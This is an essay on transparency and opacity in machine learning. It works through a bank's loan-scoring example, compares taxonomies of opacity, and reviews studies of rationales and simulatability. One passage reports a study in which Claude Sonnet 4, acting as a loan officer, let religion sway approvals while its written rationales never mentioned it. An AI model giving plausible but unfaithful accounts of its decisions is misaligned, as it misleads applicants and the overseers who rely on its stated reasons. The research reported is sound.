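# Transparency and opacity in machine learning: the forms of transparency and what rationales for decisions add to them

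## What transparency and opacity mean for a system that predicts

Transparency in machine learning means that a person can know something specific about a computer system that predicts or decides, such as how the whole system works, what one part of it does, how its makers trained it, or why it gave a particular answer. Opacity is the lack of such knowledge. The distinction matters outside computer science because banks, hospitals, courts and employers act on the output of systems that few people understand, sometimes not even their builders. A common remedy is to give reasons for each decision. These reasons may not make the system transparent, since a person can find an explanation convincing and still be wrong about what produced the decision.

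### Three ways to decide on a loan

A predictive model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are facts about a case, such as an applicant's income. The rule also contains fixed numbers, its parameters, which set how much each input counts. Take an imaginary bank that lends by this formula:

score = 2 + 0.03 × income in thousands − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

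The second line converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of zero becomes 0.5. The bank approves a loan when the probability is 0.5 or above. An applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments has a score of 2 + 1.2 − 2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan. With one late payment instead of two, the score would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60, so the bank would approve it.

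Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained logistic regressions on debt ratios, late payments and similar facts, and gave interpretability as a reason for choosing them.

The bank sets the four parameters by running a training procedure on records of old loans whose outcomes it knows. The procedure starts from arbitrary parameters, computes a probability for every old loan, measures how far those probabilities are from the actual outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For a single loan with predicted probability p of repayment, the usual penalty is −ln(p) if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower defaulted. A prediction of 0.40 gets a penalty of about 0.92 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. The average penalty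 over all the records is the training objective, which the procedure is designed to reduce. After training, the bank tests the formula on loans it kept out of the training records.

The procedure that adjusts the parameters is distinct from the formula it produces. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that both are called algorithms, which causes confusion. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the learning process from the learned prediction function, and notes that researchers usually mean the function by "the model". Knowing one doesn't mean knowing the other. An applicant with a pocket calculator can check the bank's formula without knowing how the bank arrived at 0.8 for a late payment. An engineer can know every line of the training code and still be unable to explain a prediction.

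The engineer's trouble is typical of neural networks, which the bank could use in place of its formula. A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own parameters, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-scoring system that includes such a network, with first layers of 512 and 256 units and several more after them. The connections between those two layers alone have 512 × 256 = 131,072 parameters, while the bank's formula has four. None of the 131,072 stands for late payments or anything else a loan officer would recognise. The added complexity doesn't guarantee better predictions, either. On the paper's 32,581 loan applications, models built from decision trees beat every neural network tested.

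A language model can predict whether a borrower will repay without being trained on loan records. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small language models a written list of each applicant's details and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full and a brief explanation of the estimate. The loans came from about 396,000 records of the American lender LendingClub. The researchers compared models by the chance that a randomly chosen repaid loan gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen default, so guessing scores 0.5. A tree-based model trained on the records scored 0.73, and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The language models had seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2024, so the gap is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The form of the answer matters more for transparency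 than the gap, because the formula and the neural network return only a number, whereas the language model also returns a written explanation.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from their debate about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. The process is essentially opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is.

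Under this definition, whether a system is opaque depends on the person and the time. Suppose a bank refuses an application without disclosing its formula. The decision is opaque to the applicant, who knows neither the parameters nor the threshold, but transparent to the bank's credit analyst, who has both the formula and the application. If the analyst reads the formula to the applicant the next day, the decision stops being opaque to the applicant, although no parameter has changed. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes this situation with a refused credit card, where the bank may tell the customer only that the system has decided, even if it could find out why. The party with the power chooses this kind of opacity, so advances in computer science would not remove it.

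If the bank now replaces the formula with the neural network, the analyst has all the parameters and can print out every intermediate number. Whether the refusal is opaque to her is unsettled under Humphreys's definition, because the answer depends on which elements count as relevant. Beisbart (2021) criticizes this weakness in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide the computation into a few large steps, she can know them all, so nothing is opaque. If we divide it into single multiplications, she can't know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant to anything.

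Durán and Formanek (2018) give a sharper definition in *Grounds for trust*. They treat a computation as an argument from premises to a conclusion, and call it opaque to a person who lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. Having access means being able to get at the steps. Surveying them means checking them, which requires that the argument be finite and that the person can get through it in finite time. Their wording joins the two conditions with "and", but their reasoning treats failing either one as enough to make the computation opaque. What a person has to check depends on what she already knows. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can justify each step of a program that prints "hello world" without going back to first principles for every addition.

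On this version, the formula is transparent to the analyst and the network isn't. She has access to both, but at one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, she would need over 45 working days to get from the network's first layer to its second for one applicant. That time is still finite, and Durán and Formanek accept that the limit varies with the agent, so there is no sharp border between what can be surveyed and what can't. The machine's speed doesn't matter. Creel observes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow as it happens, yet a person can go over it afterwards.

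Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek's version also escapes his dilemma, because nobody can check the network's whole computation by hand, however one divides it. He has two further complaints. The first is that an analyst who has verified that −0.4 follows from the formula has justified the score only on the assumption that the formula is right. A refused applicant wants more than that. Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification in terms of reasons, and correct arithmetic doesn't establish whether a late payment ought to lower the score by 0.8 points.

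Beisbart illustrates another complaint with a thought experiment in which super-scientist Susan knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not understand how one step affects another, or be able to tell how the result would have changed if something had been different. If Susan worked at the bank, she could confirm each multiplication behind the network's refusal, but she couldn't say whether one fewer late payment would have changed it without running the network again. With the formula, anyone can see the answer in seconds. Beisbart concludes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems closer to what troubles people about neural networks, though it gives up the clear test of whether somebody can check the steps.

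It also moves attention from particular people to humans in general, and so overlooks differences between people. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif stresses that agents differ in their interests as well as in their knowledge. An applicant refused a loan may care only about what would have secured it, while a regulator cares whether ethnicity played a part in the decision. Beisbart sees a danger in tying opacity to interests, since a process would then be transparent to anyone who took no interest in it. Each claim of transparency can avoid this by stating what is to be known and by whom.

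### Interpretability and rationales

Interpretability broadly covers the properties and methods that let people understand a model or its outputs, but more specific definitions differ. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with practitioners and academics, found no agreed distinction between interpretability and explainability, though in 10 of 15 interviews people took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a given case. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly defines interpretability in terms of a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, instead defines interpretability as the degree to which a given person can derive a meaningful understanding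 from what they observe.

A rationale is narrower. It consists of reasons offered for one particular output, whether the analyst writes them, a separate program computes them, or a language model prints them beside its estimate.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes a rationale's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For the bank's formula, "Refused because of two late payments" is faithful, since the late payments took 1.6 points off the score and one fewer would have reversed the decision. "Refused because of a high debt ratio" is also faithful, since at a ratio of 0.4 the score would be exactly zero and the bank would approve the loan. "Refused because the applicant lives in a poor district" might convince many people, but it is unfaithful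 because the formula doesn't use the applicant's address.

Nobody can settle the matter for a language model by reading a formula. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, in pairs that differed only in some added or removed detail. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. It mentioned religion in neither written rationale. It discussed the same ratio of debt to income in both, presenting it as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Each rationale would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw it alone. A single pair like this could be a fluke, but across the whole set the model approved applicants from minority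 religions 3.7 percentage points more often, far beyond what chance would explain. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Writing about credit, Pratama and Tseng similarly argue that fluent prose makes a groundless rationale more persuasive.

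### Why people ask for more than accuracy

Lipton explains why people want to interpret even models that predict well. Researchers calculate the standard evaluation measures from predictions and true outcomes alone, so anyone who also demands an interpretation must care about something those measures leave out. He argues that this demand arises when the formal objective of training does not match the real consequences of using the model.

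The bank's training objective averages penalties for missed predictions, with no term for whether the law allows a given input or whether a refused applicant can contest the result. Lipton gives the example of hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can't directly optimise the last two. A single figure can also mislead as a summary of predictive skill. In Pratama and Tseng's data, about 78% of borrowers repaid, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right about 78% of the time but useless to a lender.

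A model's objective can also stop matching its use when conditions change after training. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and they survived more often. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Credit scores have a milder version of the problem, since borrowers can raise the number of accounts counted in their score by applying for new ones, without becoming more likely to repay.

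Lipton remarks that if trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Some philosophers draw nearly that conclusion. Durán and Formanek hold that people can justifiably believe the results of an opaque computation if the process is reliable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends a version of this view for machine learning in astronomy, provided that other methods supply independent checks.

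Lipton's diagnosis explains why people want interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability can give them what they want. He allows that richer objectives could close part of the gap. A lender, for example, can train a model to account for the different costs of different errors. Müller's refused customer is harder to satisfy with richer objectives. Even a bank with a flawless predictor would owe her a reason, because people expect one another to justify such important decisions. People also want different things from interpretability, and these require different kinds of knowledge. Spotting the asthma problem requires knowing what the model does across many patients, whereas contesting a refusal requires knowing the grounds for one decision. Lipton therefore insists that any claim about interpretability specify a definition, and his own division of the concept is one of several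 rival divisions now in use.

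## How the main taxonomies divide transparency

The main taxonomies mostly classify different things. Some classify the reasons a person lacks knowledge of a system, and others classify the aspects of the system a person could know. One classifies the people who want to know and their purposes, and a 2025 international standard classifies the information an organisation can hand over. The same loan refusal can therefore be classified under all of them without contradiction. The taxonomies do conflict on a few points, mainly what it takes to know a whole model and whether transparency is a property of the system or of someone's relation to it.

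### Why the system is closed

Much of the literature starts from the list of causes of opacity in Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). Doboszewski and Elder summarise them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. All three can occur at the imaginary bank, which may refuse to disclose its formula, disclose it to an applicant who can't read an exponent, or use the neural network, which even the credit analyst can't explain. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes the last of these to a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. Training does not favour parameters that represent something people have a word for.

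The causes of opacity can occur separately. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it, but its documentation indicates that it isn't too complex to understand.

Cofone's June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* matches each cause of opacity with a remedy. People who lack the skill to understand a system need an expert to interpret it for them. When an organisation keeps secrets, somebody has to ask whether its reasons are sound. Even when the complexity is real, engineers can describe the input data, the error rates and the tests they ran.

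Cofone's main case is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation and nursing. Managers told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten appeals against refusals, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The company knew both figures, and anyone can understand them without understanding the program. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nine in ten can't be the error rate for all refusals, but the figure would have given a regulator good reason to look further. The company fought disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

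Müller sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it. In shallow opacity, as with the refused credit card, the bank could find out the reason but the customer can't. In standard opacity, as with the bank's neural network, the experts don't know either. In deep opacity, they can't possibly know. Müller criticizes Burrell for defining opacity in general from the standpoint of someone who receives a decision, which in his scheme describes only shallow opacity.

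Deep opacity concerns something other than the model, although the names suggest a single scale. Müller's examples are questions about data, such as whether a set of records is really anonymous. Suppose the bank publishes its old loan records without borrowers' names. An outsider might still identify a borrower, depending on what other records exist and what methods people invent later, and nobody can know all of those. A borrower's nationality reveals more the fewer people in the data share it, and a great deal if it is unique. This opacity would remain even if the bank replaced the network with its old formula.

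Müller's other boundary is also uncertain, because he describes standard opacity in one place as something an expert analyst can overcome and in another as extending to what experts can't find out even after research. Burrell's technical illiteracy doesn't fit easily into his scheme either. An applicant who can't read the formula doesn't know what the system does, which meets his definition of shallow opacity. But he explains shallow opacity as a choice by the party with the power, and this bank has disclosed everything.

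### What there is to know about it

A competent person who has the bank's formula, code and records could still understand some aspects of the system and not others. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One example is a proof that the procedure will settle on a unique solution.

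The bank's formula is transparent at every level, but not all simple formulas are. If the bank added 500 more inputs, nobody could work out a score in reasonable time, although the training would be as well understood as before. If it replaced "late payments" with an anonymous index computed from dozens of account statistics, the formula would no longer be decomposable. Lipton observes that neural networks often have an advantage here because they can use raw inputs that people recognise, whereas linear models may need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well.

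Creel divides transparency into three kinds, one for each stage in turning an idea into a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion when the program ran, including the hardware and input data involved. At the bank, these correspond to the formula, the software that computes it and the record of a particular application. Suppose a data feed counts one late payment twice. The applicant's score falls from 0.4 to −0.4, and the bank refuses a loan it would have granted if the data had been correct. Studying the formula and the code would not reveal the error, because it occurred in the run.

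Functional opacity also occurs outside machine learning. Creel discusses an example from Lenhard and Winsberg, in which climate scientists join many smaller models and patch the connections with code that works but has no principled basis. Although people wrote every line, they may no longer be able to state the algorithm that the whole program carries out.

Creel says she draws on David Marr's three levels for understanding an information-processing system such as human vision. Marr's top level is the problem that the system solves and why it solves that one. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, and the bottom level is the hardware. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's middle level and run transparency to his bottom one, and she adds the code between them. None of her forms corresponds to his top level, so a person could have all three at the bank and still not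 know why the bank predicts repayment rather than, say, profit.

Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* assigns one kind of opacity to the learned function and another to the learning process. Prediction opacity is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the trained model encodes. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the parameters changed during training, and it can affect even designers with full access to the process. Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions, but their terms don't quite match these. Søgaard's "training-opacity" covers only how the data led to the final parameters, whereas learning opacity also covers matters such as how quickly training converges. Boge distinguishes opacity about "how" from opacity about "what". Doboszewski and Elder take the "how" to mean how a network learns, but Greif takes it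 to mean how a model operates.

Greif also discusses a kind of ignorance that none of Lipton's levels covers, which is not knowing how a model relates to the part of the world it describes. Everyone at the bank may know that each late payment lowers the score by 0.8 points without knowing why people who pay late tend to default. Facchini and Termine call this "link opacity". Greif points out that information about a model's inner workings may not remove it.

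### Who wants to know, and for what

Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, starts from people and their purposes. He lists eight types of transparency:

1. A developer wants to understand how the system is working, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user wants a sense of what the system does and why, in order to predict its behaviour in new circumstances and come to trust it.
3. Society at large wants to understand its strengths and limitations and overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown.
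4. A user wants to understand one decision, to check that the system worked properly and to be able to challenge it.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit a decision in detail, particularly after something has gone wrong.
6. Testers want to monitor the system and check it against safety standards.
7. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into use, wants users to feel comfortable with a decision and keep using the system.
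8. The deployer wants to lead users into some action, such as buying a product.

Weller's types 2 and 3 require a general understanding of the system, which he calls global. Types 4, 5, 7 and 8 require a local explanation of one decision. Credit approval is his example of type 4.

He also separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. He considers types 1 to 6 broadly good for society as long as the explanations are faithful. In types 7 and 8 the user is the audience, but the deployer benefits. The same explanation can easily serve as both type 4 and type 8. In the bank's refusal, "two late payments" and "a high debt ratio" are both faithful rationales, but a bank that also sells debt-consolidation loans has a motive to mention only the debt ratio. The applicant would take that explanation as type 4, while the bank would be using it as type 8.

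Weller warns of this kind of selection among faithful explanations. But he also requires that a faithful explanation not hide important details, and the late payments are arguably one, which makes the case harder to judge. He admits that faithfulness is hard to define.

### What information changes hands

The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies the information itself about an AI system into four levels. It applies to any organisation and any use of an AI system. The context level covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs. The system level covers intended purposes, limitations, uses the maker rules out, logging, and tests of quality and performance. The model level covers the features the model extracts from its input, the algorithm it uses, how it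 is built, and the computing hardware. The dataset level covers the data's origin, preparation, biases and limitations.

The bank could easily fill in much of this. The formula belongs at the model level, the history of the old loan records at the dataset level, and a warning not to use the formula for mortgages at the system level. The reason for refusing one applicant has no level of its own, and the nearest heading is "logging and storing", at the system level.

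ISO/IEC defines a system as transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it. The stated purpose is better understanding, but people can receive information without understanding it, as the analyst does with the neural network's parameters. So more disclosure isn't always more useful, and Cofone argues for matching disclosure to the audience. The public could see how many people a system approves or refuses in each group, regulators could see detailed validation studies, and independent auditors could read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

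The table compares the taxonomies using five situations at the bank. Each cell gives the class a situation falls into, or the kind of transparency that is missing.

| | The bank withholds its formula from an applicant | The analyst has the network's parameters but can't explain a refusal | The engineer has the full training record but can't explain the parameters | A data feed counts a late payment twice | Outsiders might identify borrowers in the published loan records |
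|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy | Scale and complexity | Scale and complexity | Secrecy, if the bank withholds its logs | No class |
| Müller | Shallow | Standard | Standard | Shallow, if the bank could check its logs | Deep |
| Lipton | Nothing missing | Simulatability, decomposability | Algorithmic transparency | No class | No class |
| Creel | Set aside | Functional | Structural, for the training program | Run | No class |
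| Stein and Raidl | No class | Prediction opacity | Learning opacity | No class | No class |
| Weller | Type 4 | Type 2 | Type 1 | Type 5 | No class |
| ISO/IEC | Model level | Model level | Model and dataset levels | System level | Dataset level |

### Property of the system or relation to a person

Lipton, Creel and Müller disagree about how to treat the withheld formula. Lipton's definitions concern what a human could do with a model if they had it, so the formula counts as simulatable even if the bank keeps it secret. Creel sets aside concealment and lack of expertise to concentrate on the opacity that troubles skilled people. Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the formula is clearly opaque to the applicant.

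Greif finds both ways of speaking in the philosophy of AI. He thinks the difference helps explain why some authors regard opacity as a technical problem that better methods can solve, while others regard it as essential to AI systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that opacity can depend on both the system and its users. On its account, people competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to do so in practice because it has too many connections.

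Part of the disagreement is only about words. The bank's network has the same number of parameters no matter who looks at it, but there are too many to follow because of human limits. Lipton's criterion already combines the two, since by "reasonable time" he means reasonable for a person. The remaining dispute is whether the knowledge and access of particular people should count. For anyone affected by a decision they surely should, because otherwise a vendor could truthfully call a simple formula transparent while refusing to show it to anybody. Lipton's usage is still useful when an engineer is choosing which model to build and hasn't yet decided who will see it.

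### One path or the whole model

Creel objects to simulatability as a test of transparency. She argues that tracing one input to its output doesn't make the whole model transparent, because that input may have taken an unusually easy path. Suppose the bank puts a rule in front of its network that rejects any application with the income left blank. Anyone can trace such a rejection, but the trace doesn't show how the network treats a complete application.

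Lipton makes nearly the same point when he discusses decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree in which each applicant answers ten questions can contain as many as 1,023 different questions, so the whole tree is hard to take in even though one applicant's path is easy to follow. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the computation behind a single prediction.

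Creel allows that Lipton may have meant that a person should be able to follow every path, but this wouldn't satisfy her either. There are infinitely many possible inputs, and a person would need a map of the program's components and how they interact to know that they had covered every path. She calls this map structural transparency and thinks it captures the best features of both simulatability and decomposability.

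Her objection is strong against decision trees and ordinary branching programs. It has little force against the bank's formula, which puts every applicant through the same calculation. Tracing a neural network also runs into a different problem. A network like the bank's performs the same series of multiplications for every application, so an analyst who traced one application would have visited every part of the network. Like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, she still couldn't say what a different application would produce. Creel makes this point separately, noting that in all but the smallest networks it is hard to predict the outcome without tracing each step.

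### Whether the forms come apart

Creel also says that a system can have any one of her three forms of transparency without the others. Here she disagrees with Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also produce an explicit algorithm.

She has good evidence that functional transparency can occur without structural transparency. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a large astronomical project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results, which exposed coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. They had known what the packages were supposed to compute, but not how the code computed it.

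The claim that someone can have structural transparency without functional transparency is less convincing. If structural transparency is knowledge of how code realises an algorithm, it is hard to see how anyone could have it without knowing the algorithm. In Creel's best example, a person can trace every unit's response in a small neural network and still lack functional transparency, because they do not grasp how the network tells one class of images from another. But Creel says that structural transparency takes more than the ability to read the code, so this person may lack structural transparency too. Her practical advice still holds, since an engineer has to decide whether to look for an error in the algorithm, the code or the run.

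The term "algorithmic transparency" causes confusion because its meaning varies. In policy debates, it usually means that an organisation discloses the factors its algorithm uses. Lipton applies it only to training. Creel uses it at one point for what she otherwise calls functional transparency, which she applies to both the training algorithm and the trained model.

As a result, Lipton and Creel seem to contradict each other about neural networks. Lipton denies that their training is transparent, because nobody can guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. Creel says that we know how the learning algorithm works but lack knowledge of the trained network. They needn't disagree about any fact, since an engineer can know every step of a procedure without knowing what it will produce. Learning opacity is the lack of this second kind of knowledge. In Creel's terms, that knowledge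 is probably structural, because she describes structural transparency as understanding how code brings about its result.

### How the model works and what else it can tell

Lipton's three levels of transparency all concern the question "how does the model work?" He places post-hoc explanations under a separate question, "what else can the model tell me?" These explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of what mattered in one case, and comparisons with similar cases. They can be useful without describing the model's mechanism. For example, if a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar tumours, she can use them in her reasoning even if she learns nothing about the model's parameters.

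Lipton points out that human beings have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the workings of a loan officer's brain, state what each neuron contributes, or prove that her training was bound to succeed. People still ask for her reasons and often find them informative, though Lipton notes that she may decide by one process and explain by another.

He calls the division useful but not absolute, because some post-hoc methods try to establish how much particular parameters matter, which is knowledge of how the model works. LIME, a program that explains single predictions of an opaque model, is hard to classify. It fits a much simpler model to the opaque model's behaviour around a particular case. A doctor might learn from it that sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Lipton classes this as a post-hoc explanation, while Creel counts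 it as a partial form of functional transparency because it describes how the diagnosis depends on the symptoms in similar cases. But she concedes that the diagnostic system never builds the simpler model, and she calls LIME's output an "ersatz explanation".

Her concession seems to count against her classification. She defines functional transparency as knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, and many different algorithms could give the same answers for patients who resemble this one. The doctor learns how the system behaves near one case, which may be enough to reveal a suspicious pattern but doesn't show how the system reached its answer.

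Rationales therefore fall on both sides of Lipton's division. When the analyst reads from the bank's formula that two late payments took 1.6 points off the score, she reports part of how the model worked. When a separate program names late payments as the reason for the neural network's refusal, the applicant learns something more about the network, but the stated reason may not match the network's calculation. A language model can print the same sentence beside its own estimate, and the applicant can't tell from the sentence whether late payments affected that estimate at all. The question for each kind of rationale is therefore what connects it to the process that produced the decision, and how anyone could check that connection.

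## Following the whole model

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to work through the model's whole calculation. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can do this in reasonable time.

### Total size and the length of one calculation

A model can rate very differently on Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the length of one calculation. The decision tree contains 1,023 questions but uses only ten of them for each applicant. At ten seconds a question, an analyst could retrace one refusal in under two minutes but would need almost three hours to read the whole tree. Ten more levels would add less than two minutes to retracing a refusal, but the tree could grow to more than a million questions.

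The bank's formula and most neural networks have no such gap, because they use all their parameters every time, but the networks are too large to follow in either sense. If a language model has 100 billion parameters, each used in one multiplication per run, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,200 years to work through a single run. The model runs once for every word or piece of a word it writes. Some language models use only a fraction of their parameters in each run, as a tree uses only some of its questions, but even with a twentieth of them, a run would take about 160 years.

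Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. One person might allow a minute and another a month, but 3,200 years is too long by either standard. Because of these limits, he also denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are transparent by nature. A linear model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 multiplications, or nearly three hours at one a second, while a neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output takes eight multiplications.

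Researchers who compare many methods tend to give a whole type of model one label. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) list decision trees as simulatable and logistic regression as decomposable. They use measures such as tree size as stand-ins for interpretability, because they see no consistent way to compare it across such different models. On Lipton's view, however, only small trees can safely be called simulatable.

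A short path can be useful even when the whole model is large. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a lender whose model refuses an applicant if any one of many conditions is true. One might be a short credit history together with a bad past account, and another might be four bad past accounts. The model could contain hundreds of conditions, but only one has to be true for a refusal. An approval is harder to check because every condition must be false, though Rudin assumes that the lender needn't justify approvals. Creel's objection that one easy path reveals little about the rest of the model therefore matters less to a refused applicant than to a regulator who wants to know whom the model approves.

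### Two tests of whether people can predict a model

Lipton's definition leaves open how to test whether people can simulate a given model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two experiments in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what change to the input would produce a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the counterfactual task easier to run on a large scale by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output.

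The bank's formula makes both tests easy. A new applicant with an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one late payment scores 2 + 1.8 − 2 − 0.8 = 1, so the bank approves the loan. For the refused applicant with a score of −0.4, a rise in income from 40,000 to 50,000 would add 0.3, bringing the score to −0.1, and the bank would still refuse.

People can also do well on these tests without understanding the model. If a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is usually right, anyone who can read a review can usually predict the output. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so that people who gave the true answer would be right half the time. They also noticed that some explanations reveal the output, as LIME does by reporting a predicted probability, so they explained one set of cases and tested people on others.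 They compared the results with how well the same people did after seeing the examples without explanations.

Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made over 2,100 predictions about models that judged film reviews or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar typical case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. Each of these two improvements was one of ten comparisons, so either could be luck. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them on the counterfactual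 test, which is a reason to doubt studies that only ask people whether they like an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) have since applied the counterfactual test to the reasons language models give for their own answers.

### What people do with a formula they can follow

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people the model itself. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which in its simplest version was:

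price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Some participants saw this formula, and others saw a version with six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Two other groups saw one of these models as a "black box", with only its output visible. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

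The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The participants practised on ten apartments whose true prices they learned, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, and their lead over the other groups was about 12 times its standard error. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned the second comparison, but the same pattern appeared in their next experiment. This pattern supports Lipton's point about linear models, even with far fewer than 10,000 inputs, at least for people doing sums in their heads.

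Being able to simulate the model didn't make people more willing to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-input formula gave final estimates no closer to the model's price than people with the eight-input black box, though they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

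The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used another measure of how closely people followed the model. Participants priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and could revise their prices after seeing its predictions. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved half the distance, so their "weight of advice" is 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the two groups.

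The most surprising result of the first experiment was that people who saw the model's formula corrected a large error less than people who saw a black box. The error was in the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1.516 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups moved away from the model's price by similar amounts. The second experiment, with 750 participants, cut prices to a tenth to bring them closer to typical American ones and found much the same results. In the third experiment, the disadvantage of seeing a formula disappeared.

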